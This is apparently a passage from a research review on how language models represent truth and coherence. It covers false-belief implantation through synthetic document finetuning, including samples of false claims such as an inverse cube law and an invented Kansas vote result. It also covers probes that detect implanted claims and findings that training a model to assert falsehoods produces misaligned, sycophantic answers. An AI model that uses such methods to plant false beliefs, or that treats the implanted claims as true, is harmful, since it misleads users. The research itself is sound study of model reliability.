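In the cancellation mechanism, a statement counts as true if it matches the attribute the network has memorised, which is the one that appears most often in training. Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly equate truth with frequency in the training data. They also describe the truth that real models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples.

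A model would presumably represent a widely repeated error as true. Suppose nine out of ten documents about a bridge copy the same wrong opening year from an encyclopedia. The model would memorise the wrong year, and the right year would produce the mismatch that normally marks a falsehood. Text that gives only one side of a question could have the same effect, since rival claims would rarely appear in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this inference. The false attributes in their artificial data were random, so no particular error became common.

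The inference is also stronger for some errors than for others. The wrong opening year would appear mostly in accurate documents, next to true statements about the bridge. A conspiracy theory appears more often beside other falsehoods, and many of the documents that mention it refute it. A model could learn to represent such a claim as false even if the claim appeared often in its training data.

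Errors are more likely on obscure subjects because there are fewer accurate documents to outweigh a mistake. Kang and Choi reported in 2023 that models tend to favour the more frequent claim when their training data conflict. On an obscure subject, a few documents could decide which claim is more frequent. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues gives some indirect support. Before training a model on a false claim, they measured how much probability it gave to that claim over the true alternative. On most of their tests, this measure explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. But a claim can be implausible for many reasons, so the result does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

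A model can be mistaken about events after its training cutoff without having been trained on anything false. One example from Slocum and colleagues' study is the fall of the Assad regime in Syria in December 2024, which was not in Llama 3.3 70B's training data. Before any further training, the model's answers about recent events often favoured false versions in which surprising events such as this one had not happened. These versions were more plausible given its training data.

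*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in a model's activations. It applied a linear truth probe to true and false versions of various facts in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, and measured how often the probe scored the true version higher, where 0.5 is chance. This rate was at least 0.75 for some facts and 0.4 or less for the rest, all of which were events after the cutoff. For these events, the model either represented the false version as true or had no settled judgement, and a more faithful probe would not have supplied the missing information.

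### Implanting false claims with synthetic documents

Natural errors are hard to study because nobody knows exactly which documents produced them. Slocum and colleagues therefore created the evidence themselves. They wrote 24 false claims and sorted them into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example | Relation to the original training text |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it |
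| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

Their main method is synthetic document finetuning. The researchers first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact 59% voted against this. In the description, the measure passed by 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban followed. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for documents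 of each type, and writes and revises them. The researchers train the target model to predict 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it is less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

They compared this with two methods that need less compute. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the internal representation of a subject leads to a new object. For example, the subject "the optimal temperature for cake baking" would lead to 450°F instead of 350°F.

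To test how widely the models applied a false claim, the researchers gave them tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned. After training on the cake claim, for example, a model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompted and document-trained models usually applied the false claims, although less often for egregious claims in practical tasks. Some effects went far beyond the original claim. The false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Edited models often reproduced one part of a claim but did not apply it elsewhere.

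Varied documents helped the model generalise in this way. When the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single description, the model still repeated the claim if asked about it directly, but was much less likely to use it in related problems.

The robustness tests showed a clearer difference between prompting and document training. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed, while the document-trained model still said that it had passed. Document-trained models also usually kept the implanted claims when asked to find errors in a text containing them, or when another model argued against the claims over four turns. They held the egregious claims less firmly. One model used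 the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when criticising a text that stated it.

In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in the implanted claims. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned 350°F as common advice for baking cakes but still concluded with the implanted figure, 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, depending on the claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training does not reward models for questioning what they have learned.

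In these experiments, the models usually began to adopt the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and it made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The researchers also added a notice to every document saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. When asked about these documents, the models easily recognised them as false, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as strongly as training without the notice.

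Repetition can therefore outweigh clear signs that a source is unreliable, at least in this setting. Ordinary errors are contradicted more often, because a model is also trained on accurate documents about the same subject. These models, by contrast, were trained on tens of thousands of documents supporting one claim shortly before the tests.

### What probes found after the training

The behavioural results do not show whether the models represented the false claims as true or had only learned to defend them. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 35 of the altered Llama 3.3 70B models, using 200 true and false statements that assigned real people, organisations and other things to broad categories, such as company, artist or plant. They applied the probes to statements about the implanted claims, and counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false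 claim as true and the true claim it replaced as false.

Both document training and prompting produced this reversal at a high rate for most claims. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims. The probes therefore mostly indicated that one version had replaced the other, rather than that the model had come to represent both as true.

Prompting produced the reversal even though prompted models soon gave up the same claims under pressure. The state the probe measures may simply depend on the context. When the researchers told the models that their training had included false information, the readings fell more for prompted claims than for trained ones. When statements were written as a chat, the probes favoured the false claims fairly often even in the original model, so they probably did not transfer well to that format.

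A second experiment used a stricter test, which the researchers call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, including the implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for every subject.

An adversarial probe is trained on ordinary facts and on other implanted claims, both true and false, with the false ones labelled "false". It can therefore use any shared feature that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from other claims. Including true implanted claims prevents the probe from simply labelling everything recently learned as false.

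The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. In this model, at the layer tested, none of the linear patterns the probes learned from the other subjects separated these false claims from genuine knowledge.

### Disbelief or a trace of the documents

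Slocum and colleagues warn that an adversarial probe may detect how the model acquired a claim, so the model did not necessarily disbelieve every claim the probe caught. When they removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training data, the new probes caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff. These probes could use traces of synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood.

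The researchers examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Some features in the probe responded to false statements, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. A third group responded to normal or conventional things, and the probe was more likely to classify a statement as true when these features were active.

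This last group may come from the style of the synthetic documents, which contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. A document might present a false discovery as unexpected but well established, and the model could store it as both true and surprising. A probe for surprise would then flag the false claim even if the model had no tendency to reject it. The researchers also found this association with surprise in the models' answers. When they asked a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often mentioned the implanted claim.

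An adversarial probe is selected for its match with ground truth, since its labels mark the implanted claims as false even if the model judges them true. Selecting a probe this way can reduce probe fidelity. To show that the model disbelieves a claim, researchers would need evidence that it uses the difference the probe detects. They could steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether it starts to doubt the claim, but Slocum and colleagues do not report such a test. A probe's failure to flag a claim is also weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because the model could mark the claim as doubtful in a nonlinear way or at another layer.

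Some evidence that a model can believe a false claim comes from a method that does not train a classifier on labelled statements. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) applied a Jacobian lens to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. For each layer, the lens uses a linear map to estimate how an activation there affects the final output, which allows the activation to be read as words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on a false claim.

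In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained none. In a model trained on synthetic documents, they appeared no more strongly than for true facts when the answer relied on the false claim the documents had implanted. They still appeared for other false claims, so the training had not suppressed all signs of falsehood. The method could miss doubt expressed in other ways, but it gives no evidence that the model kept rejecting the implanted claim.

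Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at an unrelated task, telling real names from fictional ones. The fictional names included famous ones such as Hogwarts and newly invented ones such as the Ondari River. They measured this using next-word probabilities, not with a probe, but the result suggests that false training text can affect more than the claims it contains.

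### Asserting what the model still represents as false

Training can also change what a model says more than it changes the model's internal judgement. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can lead it to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied the gap between a model's statements and its internal judgement because they suspected that training on harmless falsehoods could have a similar effect if the model continued to represent them as false.

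The researchers chose 12 facts for which Qwen3.6-27B clearly favoured the truth and prepared two sets of false answers for each. For the "instructed-false" set, they told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly and never admit it. One instruction gave the false claim that Remain had won the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. For the "immersive-false" set, they described a world in which the false claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the questions and answers.

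After training, every model asserted its false claim, and the researchers used a linear truth probe to find out how far the internal representation had changed. They calculated what they call the surviving belief in the true fact:

surviving margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of implanted false statements) / spread of scores

The spread is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, and dividing by it makes different facts comparable. If the true statements have a mean score of 3, the false ones have a mean of 1 and the spread is 2, the margin is 1. The probe still ranks the truth higher if the margin is positive, but now ranks the false claim higher if it is negative.

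The margin distinguishes two models that give the same false answer. If a model says that Britain stayed in the European Union and its margin is clearly positive, the training has changed what it says more than what it judges to be true. If the margin is negative, its judgement appears to have changed as well. Instructed-false training often left a positive margin, while immersive-false training brought the margin below zero for most facts.

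After instructed-false training, the more strongly a model still ranked the truth above the falsehood, the more often it gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The one exception was a claim about Pluto, which led to more misaligned answers than expected from the model's margin in favor of the truth. Immersive-false training led to fewer misaligned answers than instructed-false training for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the training answers of either kind.

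Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it represents as true causes the misalignment. Their evidence is only correlational, since they did not change the internal judgement directly. Instructed-false training still produced more misalignment than immersive-false training at the same margin, so the margin cannot be the whole explanation. The two sets of answers also differed in style, and the instructed-false answers scored higher on a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what someone wants.

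Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, in five grades from slightly wrong to absurd. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for the mildest errors to more than 60% for the worst. The trained models gave wrong answers when answering freely, but they still gave more probability to the correct answer when they had to choose between written options. As the training answers became more wrong, however, the truth probe became less able to separate them from correct ones. Here misalignment rose as the probe's separation between truth and falsehood shrank, whereas in the experiment on single facts it rose as the separation grew.

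The two experiments differ in how much was taught and how false it was, so both results may be correct. But the probe and the multiple-choice test also gave different results for what the same model judged to be true, and neither measures its judgement directly. The probe may have tracked the model's judgement less accurately as training went on, or the model may use knowledge when choosing between written options that it does not use when it answers freely.

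An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that a model trained to say something false need not say it in other contexts if it can link the falsehood to an instruction. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a claim was true. When they tested it without the instruction, it no longer asserted the claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed their instructions before training, and their models learned to give the false answer in ordinary conversation. Whether the instruction was present during training may explain the difference, although the two experiments used different models and claims.

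## Why accurate judgements can contradict one another

Suppose a historian publishes a book of 1,000 independent claims and believes each of them. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of the claims is false. If exactly one is false, she is right about the other 999 and about the preface, so 1,000 of her 1,001 judgements are correct. But her judgements cannot all be true. The philosopher David Makinson described this problem, now called the preface paradox, in 1965.

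A language model could easily be in the same position. It might mark thousands of historical statements as true, along with the statement that some of what it learned about history is wrong. A single error, such as a wrong date copied from an encyclopedia, is enough to make these judgements inconsistent.

The contradiction is hard to find because it involves every judgement at once. If we leave out any one of the historian's 1,001 judgements, the remaining 1,000 could all be true. A researcher who compared them in pairs, or even 900 at a time, would find no contradiction.

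The historian could make herself consistent by deciding that her book contains no mistakes, but she would then be right about only 999 of the 1,001 statements. To become consistent without losing accuracy, she would have to find the false claim, which she cannot do from the contradiction alone.

### Consistent judgements about a different world

Judgements can also be consistent and false. When Slocum and colleagues implanted a false result for the Kansas abortion vote, they described a whole world in which that result had occurred. A model that judged every statement in that description to be true could be consistent and still wrong about the result, its cause and its consequences.

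The statements that are true in a given possible world never contradict one another. So, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a pattern in a model's activations that marks what is true in that world is as coherent as one that marks what is actually true.

We can calculate how accurate a consistent but mistaken judge would be. With two basic claims, A and B, there are four possible worlds: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. We can identify each proposition with the set of worlds where it is true, which gives 2⁴ = 16 different propositions. Suppose A and B are both true, but the judge consistently answers as if both were false. The judge is wrong about A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", but right that A and B have the same truth value.

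The judge is wrong about 8 of the 16 propositions. It misjudges a proposition when the proposition is true in either the real world or the imagined one but not both, and half of all propositions are like this. The fraction is the same for any number of basic claims and any mistaken world. On a test containing only A and B, however, this consistent judge would get every question wrong.

### Turning credences into true and false

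Coherent credences can also produce inconsistent labels. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims. Its credence that all of them are true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If we label a statement "true" when the model's credence in it is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, we will label every claim "true" and their conjunction "false". These 101 labels cannot all be correct. The same happens with as few as 69 claims.

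These inconsistent labels are still the most accurate ones available. If the credences match the real probabilities, an average of 99 of the 100 claims will be true, and rejecting the conjunction has a 63% chance of being correct, so the expected number of correct labels is 99.63. Accepting the conjunction would make the labels consistent but lower that number to 99.37, and rejecting one of the claims instead would lower it to 98.65.

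Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that any given ticket loses is 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, the model therefore accepts "Ticket 1 will lose", "Ticket 2 will lose" and so on for every ticket, as well as the certain statement that one ticket will win. Any threshold t below 1 fails in this way for a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. Only a threshold of 1 always prevents such contradictions, but it would leave the model with almost no judgements about ordinary facts.

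However, thresholds can create only limited inconsistency. If a set of statements cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible world, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.5, each accepted statement has a probability of being false below 0.5, so any two of these probabilities add up to less than 1. Two accepted statements therefore never contradict each other if the credences are coherent. With a threshold of 0.99, a contradiction needs more than 100 accepted statements.

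Researchers can use this to interpret contradictions between a probe's labels, which usually depend on a threshold of 0.5. If the probe labels both a statement and its negation "true", the threshold cannot be the only cause, because coherent credences in the two would add up to 1 and could not both exceed 0.5. Either the model's judgement is incoherent or the probe has misread it. A contradiction that appears only when many statements are taken together may come from the threshold alone, so researchers should then examine the scores behind the labels.

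A probe's probabilities help only if they are close to the model's own credences. A probe trained on labels estimates how likely a label is, given the activation, and this estimate can differ from the model's confidence in the statement. For example, a probe could output 0.8 for a statement that the model is nearly certain is true, because some similar activations came from false statements.

### What an inconsistency proves

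If a set of judgements is inconsistent, then by definition at least one of them is false, and we can know this without checking the facts. But the inconsistency does not show which judgements are false or how many.

Some contradictions set a minimum number of errors. Suppose a probe labels 1,000 statements and their 1,000 negations as true or false, and in 200 of the pairs it gives both sentences the same label. One label in each of these pairs must be wrong, so at least 200 of the 2,000 labels are wrong and the observed accuracy is at most 90%. In each of the other 800 pairs, the labels are either both right or both wrong.

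If a probe's readings for two sentences contradict each other, at least one reading doesn't match ground truth. But the model may have judged both sentences correctly, and the probe may have misread one of those judgements. We can conclude that the model made a mistake only if the probe reads its judgements perfectly.

### Why incoherent credences are less accurate than they could be

Contradictions between credences are less obvious than contradictions between labels. A model with a credence of 0.9 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation has not asserted anything impossible, but the two credences add up to more than 1. Bruno de Finetti gave two explanations of what is wrong with such credences, one based on bets and the other on accuracy. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) distinguishes these as two senses of coherence.

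De Finetti treated a credence as a fair price for a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in A should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true. If they also have a credence of 0.3 in not-A, they should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. Together the tickets cost $1.20, but exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. De Finetti proved that a set of credences is open to a guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if it is incoherent.

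Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes measuring a language model's incoherence by the size of this loss. For any finite list of statements with known logical relations, a standard optimisation method finds the combination of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. Andrews limits the total stakes to $1, where a stake is the amount that changes hands if the statement is true. For credences of 0.9 and 0.3, the best combination is a 50-cent stake on each statement, which guarantees a profit of 10 cents. The measure is zero if and only if the credences are coherent.

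De Finetti's other explanation does not involve money, so it is easier to apply to a system that has none to lose. It uses the Brier score, summed over all the statements. The table below gives the totals for three pairs of credences; lower is better.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Coherent? | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | No | 0.10 | 1.30 |
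| 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The pair 0.8 and 0.2 scores better than the incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.3 whether A is true or false. So even if we know nothing about A, we can tell that a model with the incoherent pair is less accurate than it could be.

Each pair of credences can be plotted as a point, with the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-A on the vertical axis. The ideal point is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the total Brier score is the squared distance to the ideal point. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they all lie on the straight line between the two ideal points. The point (0.9, 0.3) lies off this line. The nearest point on the line, (0.8, 0.2), is closer to both ideal points, so it has a lower Brier score whether A is true or false.

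For a statement and its negation, we can divide the total score into two parts:

total score = d²/2 + 2(t − m)²

Here d is how far the sum of the two credences is from 1, m is the credence in A at the nearest point on the line, and t is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. For the pair 0.9 and 0.3, d is 0.2 and m is 0.8. The incoherence adds 0.02 to the score, and the other part adds 0.08 if A is true or 1.28 if it is false. Replacing the credences with the nearest coherent ones removes only the 0.02.

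The last row of the table shows that coherence does not guarantee accuracy. If A is true, the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 scores 1.62, where lower is better, which is about sixteen times the score of the incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.3. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent pair, some coherent pair always scores better, but most coherent pairs do not. Andrews similarly points out that a model could pass every test of rational choice and still have both terrible probabilities and terrible goals.

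Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version of the result for any finite list of statements and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, with the scores added up over the statements. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible case. For a coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every case. This is because a coherent set comes from a probability distribution, and under a strictly proper rule every other set has a worse expected score according to that distribution. Any other set must therefore score worse in at least one case.

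In one of their examples, one event implies another, as a bridge opening in 1932 implies that it opened in the 1930s. Credences of 0.95 in the year and 0.55 in the decade are incoherent, because the bridge cannot be more likely to have opened in 1932 than in the 1930s. These credences have a total Brier score of 0.205 if the bridge opened in 1932, 1.105 if it opened in another year of that decade, and 1.205 if it opened in another decade. The coherent credences 0.6 and 0.9 score better in each case, with 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17.

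The theorem does not hold for every scoring rule. If we score each credence by its absolute distance from the truth value, credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in its negation score 0.4 if A is true and 1.6 if it is false. The two scores add up to 2, as they do for every coherent pair, so no coherent pair can do better in both cases. This rule is not proper, since a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects to do better by reporting a higher number. Later mathematicians extended the theorem, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that a version due to Pettigrew, Nielsen and Pruss still assumed a continuous rule.

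The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that results of this kind give anyone who values accuracy a reason to be coherent, even if they never bet. Training may still leave a language model incoherent. Developers usually train with a strictly proper rule, the penalty −ln p for the next word, but this rule scores predictions of words, so the model receives no direct penalty for incoherent credences in statements.

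### Accurate directions from an inconsistent map

An experiment with New York taxi routes shows that individually accurate steps can be inconsistent with one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks of the same type as language models on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "southwest". The networks learned to predict the next direction without ever seeing the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. These networks do not judge statements, but we can treat a substantial probability for a direction as a judgement that a street leads that way.

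The researchers trained separate networks on shortest routes, on shortest routes with some variation, and on random walks. Nearly 100% of the directions that each network rated most likely were legal. To test consistency, the researchers compared pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on random walks did so in about half of the cases, and the other two did so in 10% or fewer.

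Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect Four to explain how a model can predict almost perfectly and still be so inconsistent. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and they may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Testing single moves is a weak check on whether a system keeps track of the position, because very different positions allow the same next move.

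The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The inconsistency had practical effects. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

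Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers of large language models. They gave the models clues about how three people were seated, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one solution. They also compared sets of clues that were worded differently but left the same seating arrangements possible. GPT-4 accepted the same further clues after both sets in only 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models did so in 53%. All of these models are now several generations old.

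Longer training makes the taxi networks more consistent, but not fully consistent. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, the score for consistent continuations was 65%. It was 71% when the network also had to predict its own next internal state, which encourages it to summarise the route so far compactly. Every network they trained scored 100% on legal next turns, including one that scored only 32% on consistency.

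### A good map behind inconsistent answers

Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the network's output, but a network can give inconsistent route directions even if its internal map is sound. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of a network trained on the same random walks and found a largely correct internal map. They identified the current intersection using mass-mean directions, the same kind also used to read truth. For 99.6% of intersections, the readings were correct at least 90% of the time.

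The network also used this information. The researchers moved its activations from one intersection's direction to another's and checked whether the next turn was right for the new position. It was right in more than half of the attempts for 94% of the intersections they could test. Separate probes for each type of move also correctly predicted the next intersection for 89% of streets at intersections they had not been trained on.

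Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to errors about the current position. The network represents about 4,500 intersections in activations of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation lies in 244 dimensions. The directions for different intersections therefore overlap, so an activation that represents one intersection also partly represents others. This does little harm when the signal for the true position is strong. But the signal weakens when a long route is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at a different intersection.

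The model seems to fail the consistency test for the same reason. Of 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations represented the correct intersection after both routes, and the problems arose later, as the routes continued. Repeatedly strengthening the signal for the true position raised the consistency score from 52% to 69% and the share of routes without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. Some failures remained, so position errors may not be the whole explanation, though the intervention may also have corrected them only in part.

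A perfect measurement of this network would therefore give different results depending on what it measured. It would show a mostly accurate map, but also moments when the network represented itself as being at the wrong intersection. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from other intersections together made an illegal turn likely. Measuring only the strongest signal would have missed the cause of these turns.

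By contrast, in the networks trained on shortest routes, the researchers could read only 13% to 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and recovered fewer than a quarter of the streets. These networks may have poor internal maps, or they may store the information in a form that these methods cannot detect. A network that gives inconsistent answers could therefore have either a good internal map or a bad one.

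In a related experiment, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained to predict planetary orbits and did so accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further, on a few examples, to predict gravitational forces. Its predictions implied a different law of gravity for each set of data, and none of these laws resembled Newton's. But it made these predictions only after the further training, so the contradictory laws may not have existed in the original network.

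### Limits on what any judge can work out

Even an ideally trained judge would have some inconsistent beliefs, because working out everything that a set of beliefs implies takes too much computation. With 300 basic claims, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of true and false, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods can often avoid checking these combinations one by one, but no known method is fast for every set of statements.

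*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a coherent judge must be at least as confident in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, a coherent judge must give it a credence of 0. Someone who has not calculated the digit would reasonably give it a credence of 0.1, which is incoherent in either case.

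No program, however much computing time it has, can assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, be certain of the standard axioms and also be coherent. This follows from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 and J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened. The theorem is that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, there is some sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

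Suppose a coherent program of this kind existed. We could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic one by one and build a list of accepted sentences. For each new sentence, we would use the program to compute the probability that the sentence and everything on the list are all true, and the probability that its negation and everything on the list are all true. Coherence requires these two probabilities to add up to the probability that everything on the list is true. That probability is above zero, so at least one of the two must be above zero. We would then add the sentence or its negation to the list, choosing one for which the computed probability is above zero.

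The resulting list would never contradict itself, because a contradiction has a probability of zero. It would contain all the axioms, because their negations also have a probability of zero. For every sentence, it would contain either that sentence or its negation, so it would settle every question in arithmetic. If the coherent program existed, a program could produce this list, but Gödel and Rosser proved that no program can do this, so the coherent program cannot exist.

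Even a judge with unlimited computing power cannot correctly label every sentence that refers to its own labels. One example is "The judge does not label this sentence true". If the judge labels it true, it is false. If the judge labels it false or gives it no label, it is true, and the judge has failed to label it correctly. Alfred Tarski used a similar argument in the 1930s to prove that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

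The same argument applies to a language model and a perfect probe, with the sentence "A perfect probe does not read this model as judging this sentence true". If the probe reads "true", the sentence is false, but the model judges it true. If the probe gives any other reading, the sentence is true, but the model does not judge it true. The probe measures the model's judgement correctly in both cases.

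### Becoming coherent in the limit

Since no program can be perfectly coherent about arithmetic, Garrabrant and colleagues asked how close a program could come to coherence over time. They describe a judge's credences as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Each day, a separate process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices.

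A market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share every day, and once the process has proved the sentence, each new share brings a profit of 50 cents. The market has to raise the price to prevent unlimited profits.

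Traders can also profit from incoherent prices for sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the process proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved on its own. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 and know that they are worth at least $10. A market that kept offering these prices would allow unlimited profits, so a logical inductor has to correct them eventually. This requirement is weaker than de Finetti's, under which even a single guaranteed loss counts as incoherence.

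Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that meets this standard, and proved that the credences of any logical inductor become fully coherent in the limit. A logical inductor also learns to give high credences to theorems before it sees their proofs, if an efficient program can generate the list of theorems. If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient program can find, the inductor learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a credence of about 0.1.

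It can also deal with some self-referential sentences by not labelling them definitely true or false. One example is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

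These results give no useful guarantee for any particular day. Changing the prices on a finite number of days does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so a logical inductor's credences could be wildly incoherent for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their program is impractical and that their bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor. Their work shows that a computable judge can approach coherence, but it does not establish how coherent a language model should be after a given amount of training.

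None of these limits explains why a model would fail on simple statements. Checking a judgement of "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" against judgements of its two parts takes one step, without a long proof or self-reference. Checking "Paris is not in France" against "Paris is in France" is just as simple, yet the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested did badly on short sentences containing "not". These failures must come from how networks represent such sentences or how probes read them.

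## How networks represent negated, combined and multi-step statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes did worse than guessing on negated sentences, which they made by inserting "not" into statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". Probes trained on LLaMA 30b by Azaria and Mitchell's method correctly classified 81% to 83% of the original statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

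A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a sentence and its negation the same label. If it labelled 82% of the original sentences correctly, it would label only 18% of their negations correctly. The actual scores on negations lie between 18% and 50%, so the word had some effect on the probe's labels, but far too little for it to get most negations right.

Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the facts whose negations they would test, and added 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in ordinary statements but not in slightly different ones. But the 550 negations were only about 3% of the training statements, so a probe could misclassify them with little effect on its training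 loss.

Suppose a probe labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. The model's own judgements may contradict each other, or the probe may be measuring something other than truth, such as whether the model associates Paris with France. The network may also not yet have combined "not" with the rest of the sentence at the layer where the probe reads, in which case that layer contains no finished judgement.

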